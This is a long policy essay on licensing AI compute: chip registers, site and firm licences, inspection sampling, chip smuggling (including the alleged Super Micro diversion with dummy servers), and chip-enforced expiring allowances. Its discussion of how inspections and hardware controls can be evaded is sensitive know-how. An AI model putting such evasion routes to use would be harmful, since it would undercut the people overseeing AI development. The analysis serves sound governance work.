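# Whether compute licences should attach to hardware, sites or licensed firms

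## What a compute licence is and what it can attach to

A compute licence is official permission, with conditions, to hold, operate or use compute above some threshold. Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of it comes from accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors specialised for the calculations AI needs. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, and often one company owns the chips, a second runs them and a third rents time on them over the internet. A government that wants to license compute must therefore decide whether to attach the licence to the individual chip, the data centre or one of these companies.

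### Why regulators look to compute

Developers of AI need data, algorithms and compute. Datasets and programs can be copied, but a chip can only be in one place at a time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) rests much of its case for governing compute on that difference. Training a leading system takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can notice it. Sellers can withhold chips, and inspectors can count them and look up how fast each one is. The supply chain is also very narrow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might enforce AI treaties, points out that one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet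 machines that print the finest circuits.

Counting the chips in practice has proved harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which estimated the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million of them, about 78 per cent, to the company that owns them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown. Epoch AI's separate catalogue of buildings accounts for only 15 per cent of the chips. The catalogue covers only large facilities visible in public sources, so a government with legal powers would locate more. But outsiders currently know far more about who owns AI chips than about where the chips are, which is directly relevant to the choice between licensing firms and licensing sites.

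Regulators can use compute to control how AI models are trained, but it gives them little control over what happens afterwards. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a model which took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. Better algorithms also make compute less reliable as a basis for regulation. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year, so nobody can say with confidence how long a threshold set today will hold. Some capable systems also take relatively little compute to train. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, point to AlphaFold 2, which beat human performance at predicting protein folding with about a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-4. A threshold low enough to cover a dangerous specialised model of that size would also cover many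 harmless ones.

### Licences, registers and reports

A licence is a permission without which an activity is unlawful. An authority can refuse to grant it, attach conditions to it, and suspend or revoke it if the holder breaks those conditions. Policy proposals often include weaker instruments alongside compute licences.

A chip register records each chip's identity, owner and location, but registering a chip confers no right to use it. Similarly, when a company files a report, it tells the government about something it was free to do anyway. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the reporting rules in the United States executive order of October 2023. Developers had to report training runs above a threshold, and cloud providers had to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, until a later order revoked the scheme in January 2025. In Malaysia,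 a minister said on 12 November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import, according to *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

An export licence permits a shipment. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licences for advanced chips. They mainly govern the chips until they lawfully arrive, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the American rule of November 2026 also covers their remote use after delivery.

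A reporting scheme becomes a licence in effect if companies must take part to get chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) groups the possible duties of AI companies into four kinds: notifying the government before a frontier training run, informing it about security, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests. The paper then suggests that access to the newest chips could depend on taking part, in which case a company that stopped reporting would lose its supply.

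Engineers also use "licence" to mean a cryptographic authorisation that a chip checks before it does certain work, as in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). The authority could require one only for a very large training run, or for any use, and could revoke it by declining to renew it. The mechanism can enforce a legal permission, but officials still have to decide who should get that permission and on what terms.

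As of 1 December 2026, no known law requires a company to get a general licence before holding AI compute in its own country, though China's domestic rules are the main uncertainty. Ansari's survey of the European Union, the United States and Britain found that all three rely on developers' self-reported figures. American proposals on frontier models and data centres were still bills on 18 November, when the law firm Crowell & Moring reviewed them in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Norwegian lawmakers are considering a licensing system for data centres, according to Legal 500's *Data Centres* (2026), while the European Commission has proposed speeding up building permits.

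Singapore comes closest. Its parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. Under Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), operating a data centre with an IT load of 3 megawatts or more will require a licence once a minister sets a starting date. But that load includes all computing equipment, so a bank's servers count the same as AI chips. The licence also has a different aim, environmental sustainability, according to the responsible ministry's announcement, MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026). The announcement also describes a second licence, for large cloud providers and for co-location and cloud data centres of at least 10 megawatts, which aims at resilience against outages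 and other disruptions.

### The holder and the anchor

Every compute licence has a licence holder, the legal person answerable for meeting its conditions, because a chip or a building cannot keep records, admit an inspector or pay a fine. The licence's anchor is the chip, site or firm that defines the permission.

Under Singapore's law, the data centre's operator holds the licence, but the licence attaches to the site. The operator is whoever controls the data centre's operating, maintenance or environmental policies, or the company with the greatest authority if several share that control. Each licence covers a particular data centre and must specify the IT load at which it may run. A company that only keeps its servers in the building does not need this kind of licence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty,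 similarly distinguishes between owner and site. Owners could keep their chips and continue using them for permitted work, but they would have to house them in monitored facilities.

One can identify a licence's anchor by asking which changes require new permission from the regulator. If the licence attaches to chips, replacing a failed accelerator requires new permission even when the new one goes into the same rack. If it attaches to the site, the operator can swap chips up to the permitted capacity but cannot move them to another site. If it attaches to the firm, the operator can do both, but would need new permission if someone bought the firm. A regulator can check more than the anchor. Singapore's authority, for example, will license sites but must also consider the applicant's experience in running data centres.

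### An example operator

A hypothetical company operates 24,000 H100-class chips, 16,000 at site A and 8,000 at site B. A leasing company owns the chips, and the operator rents part of the capacity to tenants, customers who use the chips remotely. A regulator could plausibly license the owner, the operator or a large tenant.

Comparing such a holding with a legal threshold takes a unit. American export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation, that is, the number of binary digits in each value the chip handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so:

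TPP of one H100 = 990 × 16 = 15,840, or about 15,800

Multiplying by bit length keeps TPP the same when a chip doubles its speed by halving its precision. TPP is a rate, but rules about training usually count the total operations in a run; the 2023 American order and several later proposals set the threshold at 10²⁶. The table gives both measures for the example operator. The power figures follow Koopmanschap and Barten in treating 10 megawatts as equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s, and the last row assumes, for illustration, that the chips average 40 per cent of their peak rate.

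| | Site A | Site B | Both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 16,000 | 8,000 | 24,000 |
| TPP | 253 million | 127 million | 380 million |
| Approximate power | 16 MW | 8 MW | 24 MW |
| Time to perform 10²⁶ operations | 6 months | 12 months | 4 months |

Splitting the fleet across two sites changes the result under some thresholds. Site B alone falls below the 10-megawatt threshold of Singapore's resilience licence and below the size at which satellites reliably pick out a data centre, which Koopmanschap and Barten also put at about 10 megawatts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats compute as large-scale from thousands of high-end chips upwards, even if the chips are spread over many locations, so both sites qualify, singly and together. The revoked American order would not have covered either site, because the whole fleet reaches only about a quarter of its threshold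 of 10²⁰ operations a second at 16-bit precision. The November 2026 export rule has a much lower trigger, which Katten gives as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. For a training run, the right-hand column matters most if the sites are linked data centres, joined by a network into one pool of compute.

### What the licence is for

Governments could want a compute licence for at least three purposes, and the best anchor for one may be a poor choice for another.

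One aim of a compute licence is to keep compute from barred users, such as companies under sanctions. Chips can reach these users through diversion, which means moving chips to a place or user that their licence does not allow. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's minister described parties that rented space in local data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. But a barred user can also rent computing time from abroad while every chip stays where the records place it. Checking serial numbers or visiting the site would then reveal nothing wrong, and the evidence would lie in what the operator knows about its tenants.

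Overseeing large training runs is a different task, because the concern is how much compute is used together to train one model. A single H100 hardly matters, but 24,000 used together do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* regards the burden of oversight as small, since only a few companies can carry out frontier runs and they do so once or twice a year. The difficulty is adding up the compute used in one run, because a regulator has to know whether sites A and B are being used for the same job and whether a tenant at either site is also renting from other operators.

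The most demanding purpose of a compute licence is to make it possible to order a pause in AI development. Crowell & Moring report that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress in 2026 to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to guard against its risks. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what a pause order would require. Governments would gather all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres, track new chips from production onwards, and verify that nobody was using them for prohibited training. Existing models could keep running. If states did not trust the monitoring, the last resort would be to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, which would also stop the ordinary work of the data centres' tenants. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes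 a more direct method, in which each chip has a limited compute budget and stops when the authority declines to renew it.

Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI development requires largely the same infrastructure as halting it. This is plausible if a government wants high assurance about what happens inside data centres. It is much less plausible if the government is content to rely on legal liability or companies' own safety reports, which Barnett accepts require less monitoring.

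### Four tests for an anchor

Whatever a licence attaches to, one question is whether the authority can find a breach without relying on the holder's word. Each kind of evidence is incomplete. An electricity meter shows that a site is busy, but The Vanguard USA cites an argument by Tom's Hardware that it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of accelerators from power use alone. Ownership records identify the leasing company but not what its chips are computing.

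The next test is how a licence handles transfers, since owners resell chips, leases end and companies merge. In Singapore, a licence transfer is void without the authority's written approval. That rule covers one operator replacing another, but it leaves open what should happen if the leasing company sells all 24,000 chips to a new owner and nothing changes in either building.

A licence can also fail because of gaps in its rules, records or inspections. For example, its threshold might count sites separately, or its drafters might leave out a category of user. Singapore exempts data centres that the government operates on its own premises and those that universities dedicate to research. Such exemptions may do little harm to an energy policy, but in a licence for overseeing training runs they could leave out some of the compute that the regulator most needs to see.

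The remaining test is who is harmed when the authority revokes a licence. Heim and colleagues warn that officials could abuse control over compute, and they recommend judicial review among other safeguards. Even a revocation made in good faith can harm the wrong people. Suppose an operator runs sites A and B, and one tenant at site A breaks the rules. Revoking the licence for site A cuts off every other tenant there and leaves site B running. Revoking the operator's licence stops both sites. Withdrawing permission for only the chips the tenant was using does the least damage, but it achieves little if the operator can quickly move the tenant to other chips. In all three cases, the leasing company may lose rent even though it broke no condition.

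## Licensing each chip by serial number

Under a chip licensing scheme, each entry in the chip register would serve as permission to hold that chip. The entry would also name the licence holder and any conditions on the chip's use, and holding an advanced chip without a valid entry would be an offence. To revoke a licence, officials would cancel the entry and order the holder to store, sell or surrender the chip. The chip would keep working in the meantime unless its manufacturer had built in a way to stop it. American regulators already track the most dangerous radioactive sources by serial number. The scheme works only if the entries match the hardware and someone quickly notices any mismatch.

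### Two proposals from 2023

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a directory of chip owners as part of a system to check that nobody breaks agreed rules on large training runs. Fewer than two dozen factories could then make chips with fine enough circuits for efficient AI training, so monitors could count what each factory produced. The factories send finished wafers, the silicon discs that carry many chips each, to other companies for cutting and packaging. If a wafer or chip went missing, its most recent holder would be responsible. This chain of custody would end when the directory listed the chip's final owner and unique number. Inspectors would then pick chips at random, compare serial numbers, look for tampering and read a log of each chip's recent training work.

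*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had the narrower aim of keeping exported chips out of China. According to the paper, BIS has no reliable way of knowing where exported chips are supposed to be. Under its proposal, BIS would collect this information as a condition of export licences, which it would normally grant, and owners would have to report any chip they resold, destroyed or lost. Every two weeks BIS would draw serial numbers at random and tell the owners to post those chips to the nearest American commercial office. The deadline would be short enough to give some assurance that each chip was already in the right country. Staff would check the chip's serial number, look for tampering and return it within a day or two.

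Later assessments broadly agree that governments could start on the paperwork and physical inspections now. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in. They also expected tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can increasingly train one model across many small sites. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) argued that BIS could use its existing powers to require a notification for every export, re-export and change of ownership.

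Doing the same job remotely is much harder. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its electronic proof of identity and location. Ansari points out that export controls depend on officials being able to verify who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion through third countries, but don't give them the means to do either. He would accept tamper-evident hardware, on which interference leaves traces an inspector can find, instead of waiting for tamper-proof hardware.

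### One chip from factory to scrap

Suppose one of the 8,000 chips at the example operator's site B had been in such a register from the start. Its manufacturer would have reported its model, performance and serial number. Manufacturers often burn this number into the chip, where software can read it, and also print it on the outside. The printed number is much less trustworthy, because two objects can carry the same label. The factory should also list chips that fail its tests. Otherwise, it could write off a working chip as a reject without anyone checking.

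The chip would probably change hands more than once before reaching site B. A server maker might buy it, build it into a server and sell the server to the leasing company. Both parties should confirm each sale, since a seller acting alone could record a delivery that never happened. The leasing company would then appear in the register as the owner, and the operator as the company with physical custody. If a buyer is a shell company, though, officials will learn very little from its name in the register, even when the serial number is accurate.

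When installing a chip, the operator would report its server, rack and site. The likely mistake is to copy the serial numbers from the supplier's packing list before anyone has opened the boxes, so that the entry records only what the supplier claimed to have sent. If the operator later moved the server to another site, it would have to update the address. Staff could easily forget to do this, because an internal move involves no invoice or change of owner.

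Repairs would generate most of the entries. CNAS estimates that about 5 per cent of A100s, the generation before the H100, fail each year in heavy use. The estimate is rough because CNAS started from the manufacturer's specification and assumed that chips fail about five times as often in practice, as they did in one older supercomputer. At that rate the example operator would replace 1,200 chips a year, or about 23 a week. Each time, a technician removes the failed chip, fits a spare and sends the old one away, perhaps to be refurbished for another customer, so the register has to follow both chips. It also has to include the spares on the shelf, because they work as well as the installed chips but a count of occupied slots would miss them.

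A resale needs the same double confirmation as the first sale, but the parties may be smaller and in different countries. Records are likely to be worst for scrapped chips. Owners gain nothing from reporting a worthless chip, so outdated entries accumulate, while a false report of destruction would hide a working chip from the authority. The authority could require a certified recycler to confirm each serial number. It could also take a deposit when the chip is new and refund it in stages while the entry remains accurate. Shavit suggests an investigation whenever one owner reports many chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition.

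### Dies, modules, servers and racks

Lawmakers would have to decide what counts as one chip. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. An H100 has one main processor die, but Nvidia's later B200 joins two, so a rule that counted dies would count every B200 twice. Technicians replace whole modules, each a packaged processor on a small board, rather than individual dies. An H100 server typically holds eight modules, and some newer Nvidia racks hold 72 processors.

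Licensing larger units would reduce paperwork, since the example operator would need 24,000 entries for modules but only 3,000 for servers. However, a number on a server's case does not show what is inside, and an inspector could find every case in place with some of the modules gone. The module is therefore the most practical unit, with the server, rack and site recorded as details that can change. The authority could also let operators replace a failed module with an identical one if they notify it within a few days. Otherwise the example operator would need about 1,200 new permissions a year to keep its fleet at the same size.

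### Chips that never entered the register

When Shavit wrote in 2023, companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips that governments could not necessarily locate. The problem is now much larger, since Epoch AI's count includes some 4.5 million frontier chips not matched to a particular company. A new register would need a deadline for declaring existing chips, and officials could compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales and warranty records. The authority could also forbid repairers from servicing unlisted chips, but this would work slowly because, at a 5 per cent annual failure rate, fewer than a quarter of those chips would need a repair within five years.

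Older chips matter less as newer ones improve. Until then, Shavit notes, inspectors cannot reliably detect training runs small enough to fit on the unlisted chips. If a country had 20,000 undeclared H100s, inspectors could check all the declared ones, find no violations, and still not rule out a training run on the undeclared ones.

A country can require importers to register foreign chips, provided the law defines the chips by performance and not by manufacturer. It cannot require registration of chips that another country makes and keeps, such as the Huawei processors that China's SMIC produces. CNAS found in 2025 that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China were trained on Chinese chips, but that share could rise as Chinese production improves. Shavit proposes that an international consortium monitor every advanced factory and detect new ones by tracking sales of chipmaking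 machines. This would require the cooperation of the countries that build the factories, so a purely national licence cannot depend on it.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose that 240 of the example operator's 24,000 chips, or 1 per cent, are missing. A chip picked at random from the register is then present with probability 0.99. The chance that 300 picks all land on chips that are present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so an inspector who checks 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. CNAS uses the general formula:

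n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

Here n is the number of checks, p is the desired chance of finding a missing chip, and q is the share of chips missing. The number of checks needed grows quickly as q falls.

| Chips missing | Share of the fleet | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 5% | 59 |
| 240 | 1% | About 300 |
| 24 | 0.1% | About 2,800 |
| 8 (one server) | 0.03% | About 7,500 |
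| 1 | 0.004% | 22,800 |

The lower rows assume that an inspector would not check the same chip twice. Without that correction, the formula would give more checks for a single missing chip than the operator has chips. Sampling can detect the loss of hundreds of chips with relatively few checks, but it is impractical for detecting the loss of one server. This limitation is probably acceptable for a licence meant to control large training runs.

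The 95 per cent figure also depends on the inspector picking chips individually. It would be easier to open 38 servers and check all eight chips in each (304 chips in total). But if the 240 missing chips had left as 30 complete servers, the inspector would have only about a 32 per cent chance of choosing at least one of them. Losses are likely to be clustered in this way because companies ship and sell whole servers.

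Late paperwork causes false alarms. If the operator recorded repairs two weeks late, about 46 of its listed chips would be somewhere else at any given time. A check of 300 chips would then find at least one missing from its listed location about 44 per cent of the time, even if nobody had diverted any. Inspectors would need time to trace each mismatch before treating it as a breach.

Inspectors would also have to check in both directions. They can discover missing chips by picking serial numbers from the register and looking for the matching chips. To find unregistered chips, they have to pick chips in the data centre and look up their serial numbers in the register.

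The 2023 proposals would check far fewer of any one company's chips. CNAS calculated that checking about 1 in every 2,000 exported chips each year would give 90 per cent confidence that smugglers had not diverted 10,000 or more within any six-month period. The example operator would face 12 checks a year at that rate. If 240 of its chips were missing, those checks would have only an 11 per cent chance of revealing it. CNAS designed its programme to detect smuggling on a national scale, so an authority that wanted to verify each licence holder's entries would have to inspect far more chips.

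Finding out what chips have been used for takes even more inspections. Shavit estimated that, in a world with 10 million chips, it would take about 232,000 checks a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. CNAS's scheme would need about 5,000 a year for the same number of chips. Shavit's figure is higher because a prohibited run might use only a small share of the world's chips, and each chip would save evidence of its work only occasionally. Shavit estimated that the checks would require about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

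### How many chips have gone missing

Nobody has counted the chips smuggled into China, so the available figures come from models. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It simulated smuggling through shell companies that buy from resellers and through cloud companies that pass on part of their purchases, and it used news reports to set the size of each route.

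The most detailed recent estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total up to the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This unit counts more powerful chips as several H100s. The median would be roughly a third of China's computing power.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it added up public allegations of diversion, discounted them for possible errors and scaled them up on the assumption that about a quarter of diversion comes to light, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the estimated number of sellers inside China by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. The first estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on evidence from tax evasion and corporate fraud. Combining the estimates narrowed the range, but some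 of the same cases appear in both, so the true uncertainty may be wider than the published interval.

The individual allegations are more informative than their total for designing a register. They add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90 per cent of them: the Super Micro case and one concerning Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. The gap does not prove diversion, since the remaining chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia had not catalogued. But if losses really are this concentrated, random checks of a few hundred chips at each large buyer would be enough to find them.

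Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such gaps can have innocent causes, and customs data cannot show which servers moved. If both countries' declarations included serial numbers, officials could identify the individual machines and their last registered owner.

### The Super Micro case

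In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone (The Vanguard USA, *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*).

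Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Liaw denies the charges. Chang remains a fugitive, and the allegations against both are unproven. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, writes that the court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, but no stronger source confirms the new date. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, and the company's statement, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), describes the alleged conduct as a breach of company policy.

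If the allegations are accurate, a chip licence could have alerted officials at the time of purchase. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips. Even if all of them had been H100s, running them would have taken a data centre of roughly 80 megawatts, and prosecutors say the buyer could neither store nor use that many servers. An official who had to approve each new batch for a named site could have asked in 2024 where the machines were going. Officials would have had no reason to ask if the register merely accepted the buyer's entries.

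Random checks might have exposed the diversion during 2025. Suppose the buyer had all 80,000 chips in its name and half of them were missing. At CNAS's rate, it would face about 40 checks a year. Five checks would take about seven weeks and have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing. Earlier, with only 20,000 chips in the buyer's name, five checks would have taken six months. These figures assume that the host country allowed the checks and that the company could not get a missed deadline excused.

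An inspection took place in December 2025. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, the indictment alleges that Sun helped to stage dummy servers for a Commerce Department officer after the real ones had gone to China. The Vanguard USA adds that the dummies allegedly carried the serial number labels of real machines. An inspector who compared the labels with a register would have found that they matched. But the dummies did not work, so an inspector who switched on a few servers at random and tried to read the numbers stored in their chips would have discovered the problem.

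A week after the indictment, a US House committee approved a bill that would make chipmakers do more to prevent smuggling, as Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports. The bill relies on chipmakers, whereas a chip register relies mainly on owners and inspectors.

### Cost, secrecy and false confidence

Critics can reasonably doubt that the responsible agencies could run a register this large. BIS has fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million for all its export controls, of which chips are a small part, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*. CNAS counters that inspections are cheap, estimating that 5,000 postal checks a year would cost about $11.8 million, most of it for staff and offices. At CNAS's rate of $200 per postal check, checking 300 of the example operator's chips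 would cost about $60,000, whereas all the operator's chips would have cost nearly $1 billion at $40,000 each.

The disruption to operators is a more serious objection. CNAS argues that data centres already replace 10 to 100 times as many chips through ordinary failures as its inspections would require. That holds for its sample of 1 in 2,000 chips, but with 300 checks a year the example operator would have one inspection for every four repairs. Checking the chips on site would be less disruptive than posting them, but inspectors would have to travel. CNAS would exempt purchases of eight or fewer chips to spare small users, but the authority would then need to add up purchases by companies under common ownership.

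Companies may also object that a register would reveal how fast they are growing and where they plan to expand. Postal checks keep inspectors out of the building, and Shavit would let owners remove storage devices before sending a server to a neutral site. Some of the information is less secret than it seems, since Nvidia had evidently catalogued much of Megaspeed's equipment. These points address concerns about inspections better than concerns about the register itself. A database of every advanced chip and its address would be valuable to foreign intelligence services and thieves, so the authority would have to protect it. The authority could limit the damage from a leak by storing owners and locations separately.

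The most serious objection is that officials might come to trust the register because it looks complete. The Super Micro allegations, which involve correct serial numbers attached to the wrong machines, show how this could happen. An authority can reduce the danger by publishing the results of its random checks. Suppose an inspector picked 300 of the example operator's chips at random and found 290 in place, six with late paperwork and four missing. The authority could then estimate that about 320 were missing from the whole fleet, and order a full count before renewing any of the operator's licences.

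## Licences that the chip itself enforces

When officials cancel a chip's entry in a register, the chip can keep working until they find it and its holder obeys the order to switch it off. Offline licensing is a proposal to build the permission into the chip, so that it runs at full capacity only while it holds a signed, expiring allowance. A smuggled chip would lose most of its value once its allowance ran out, unless the new holder could get another from the authority. The chip needs no internet connection, because an allowance is a small file that staff can carry into the data centre on a storage device.

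Chips that shut themselves down still exist mostly as designs. Remote checks of a chip's location are much further along. Nvidia now offers one, and Congress may soon require some form of tracking for exported chips.

### How an allowance works

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how to license existing chips by changing only their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware. The owner sends the authority its chips' identity numbers by email or through a website. If the authority approves, it writes a licence file for each chip, containing the chip's identity number and a licence number. The file also limits how many clock cycles the chip may run, which are ticks of the timer that keeps its circuits in step. The authority signs the file with a private key, a secret number that only it holds. Every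 chip stores the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but not create one.

When the chip starts up, it checks its memory for a licence and tests it in four ways. The identity number on the licence must match the chip's own, and the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before, so that the owner cannot use the same licence twice. The allowance of cycles must be a sensible figure, and the signature must be genuine. If the licence passes, the chip records its number, adds the cycles to a meter and works normally while the meter counts down. At zero the chip halts and searches for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does not compute.

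Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last an H100 a little over six days at about 1.8 billion cycles a second. The example operator would need about 1.4 million such licences a year for its 24,000 chips. Software could request and install nearly all of them, but the chips might run out of room to record them. Petrie would prefer to record used licences in memory that the chip can write only once, and he guesses that a chip has tens or hundreds of spare bits of this kind. If a chip had 100 spare bits and used one per licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover a five-year life.

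Longer allowances reduce administration but make it slower to stop the chips. If each chip held a month's allowance, the last chip might not halt until a month after the authority stopped renewing licences. The example operator's fleet could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations during that month, a quarter of a 10²⁶-operation training run. The operator would also want spare licences, because in Petrie's basic design a chip loses its unspent allowance when it powers off. A power cut at site A would erase the allowances on 16,000 chips. One spare licence for each chip would protect the operator's tenants but could double the time a stop order takes. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licences, the authority could ask for electronic proof that the chips have used the earlier ones.

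An expired allowance need not stop a chip completely. Ansari describes a design from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which an unlicensed chip slows to 1 per cent of its normal performance. The example operator's fleet would then do the work of about 240 chips. That might let tenants save their files, but it would be far too slow to train a large model.

### What chips can count today

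Besides clock cycles, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers arithmetic operations, energy, data moved to and from memory, and data exchanged with other chips as measures of use. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and his aim was only to switch chips on or off. But cycles measure time more than work. A chip that is waiting for data uses up its allowance as fast as one working at full capacity. Newer chips also do more in each cycle, so the authority would need to set a different allowance for each model. An allowance in operations would be easier to compare with legal thresholds such as 10²⁶ operations.

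Existing chips have some of the necessary parts. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for operations, memory use, power and traffic between chips. Engineers built them to find faults, so they offer little protection against an owner who wants to falsify the readings. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product brief that the H100 runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer and can refuse outdated versions, which implies it has some protected memory. On that basis, he estimates that developers could produce a first version in three months and a sturdier one in six, and that the system could be in use within a year.

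That was in 2024, and in April 2026 Ansari still classed metering and off-switches on the chip as needing research and development, a category for ideas without working prototypes. His ratings rely on public documents, so a chipmaker may have got further in private. Parts of the system have commercial precedents. Intel sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence, and in 2021 Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards. Petrie expects licensing to be simpler than the mining restriction, because the firmware would not have to detect a particular kind of work.

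Any firmware system is vulnerable because the owner has physical possession of the chip for years. Stronger versions need new hardware. In a later design by Petrie, which Ansari describes, thousands of small security circuits each control part of the chip and shut it down when the allowance ends. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors. The time needed to introduce the new chips is a bigger obstacle than the space the circuits take up. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work began in 2027, coverage would not be wide until some time between about 2032 and 2035. Even then, the realistic aim would be hardware that shows signs of tampering, not chips that could withstand a determined state.

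### Why one chip's allowance does not reveal a training run

Expiring allowances suit export control, because each diverted chip is a breach in itself. They are much less suited to overseeing large training runs. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 40 per cent of that rate, over the 2.6 million seconds in a month, one chip performs:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²¹ operations

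After about four months, when the example operator's 24,000 chips had together performed 10²⁶ operations, each chip's meter would show about 4 × 10²¹. The meter on a chip that had spent those four months answering unrelated customers' queries at the same rate would show the same figure. Spreading the run across more chips would make it even harder to detect from any one meter.

| Chips working on one run | Operations by each chip | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
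|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10²³ | 8 years |
| 8,000 (site B) | 1.3 × 10²² | 12 months |
| 24,000 (both sites) | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 10²¹ | 1 month |

A lower limit on each chip would not solve this. To keep the example operator below 10²⁶ operations a year, the authority would have to cut every chip to a third of its normal use, and all the tenants would lose two-thirds of their capacity. A company with 100,000 chips could still complete the run under that limit.

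*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges the problem and suggests central licence servers or limits on the size of clusters. With a central server, the authority could issue one allowance for all 24,000 chips and deduct each chip's use from it. If the allowance were 10²⁵ operations, the operator would have to apply again after about 12 days, and the authority could ask what the chips were doing. But the total used would not show whether the chips had done one large run or a hundred small jobs, so the authority would need other evidence.

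Limiting the size of clusters would require more new hardware. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could encrypt the data they send each other, and that only an approved group of chips would receive the keys to read it. The group would have to change constantly, because the example operator replaces about 23 chips a week. Advances in training also make such limits less useful. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites Google DeepMind research in which developers trained large models with about a hundredth of the usual data traffic between chips, which makes it easier to spread a single training run across linked data centres.

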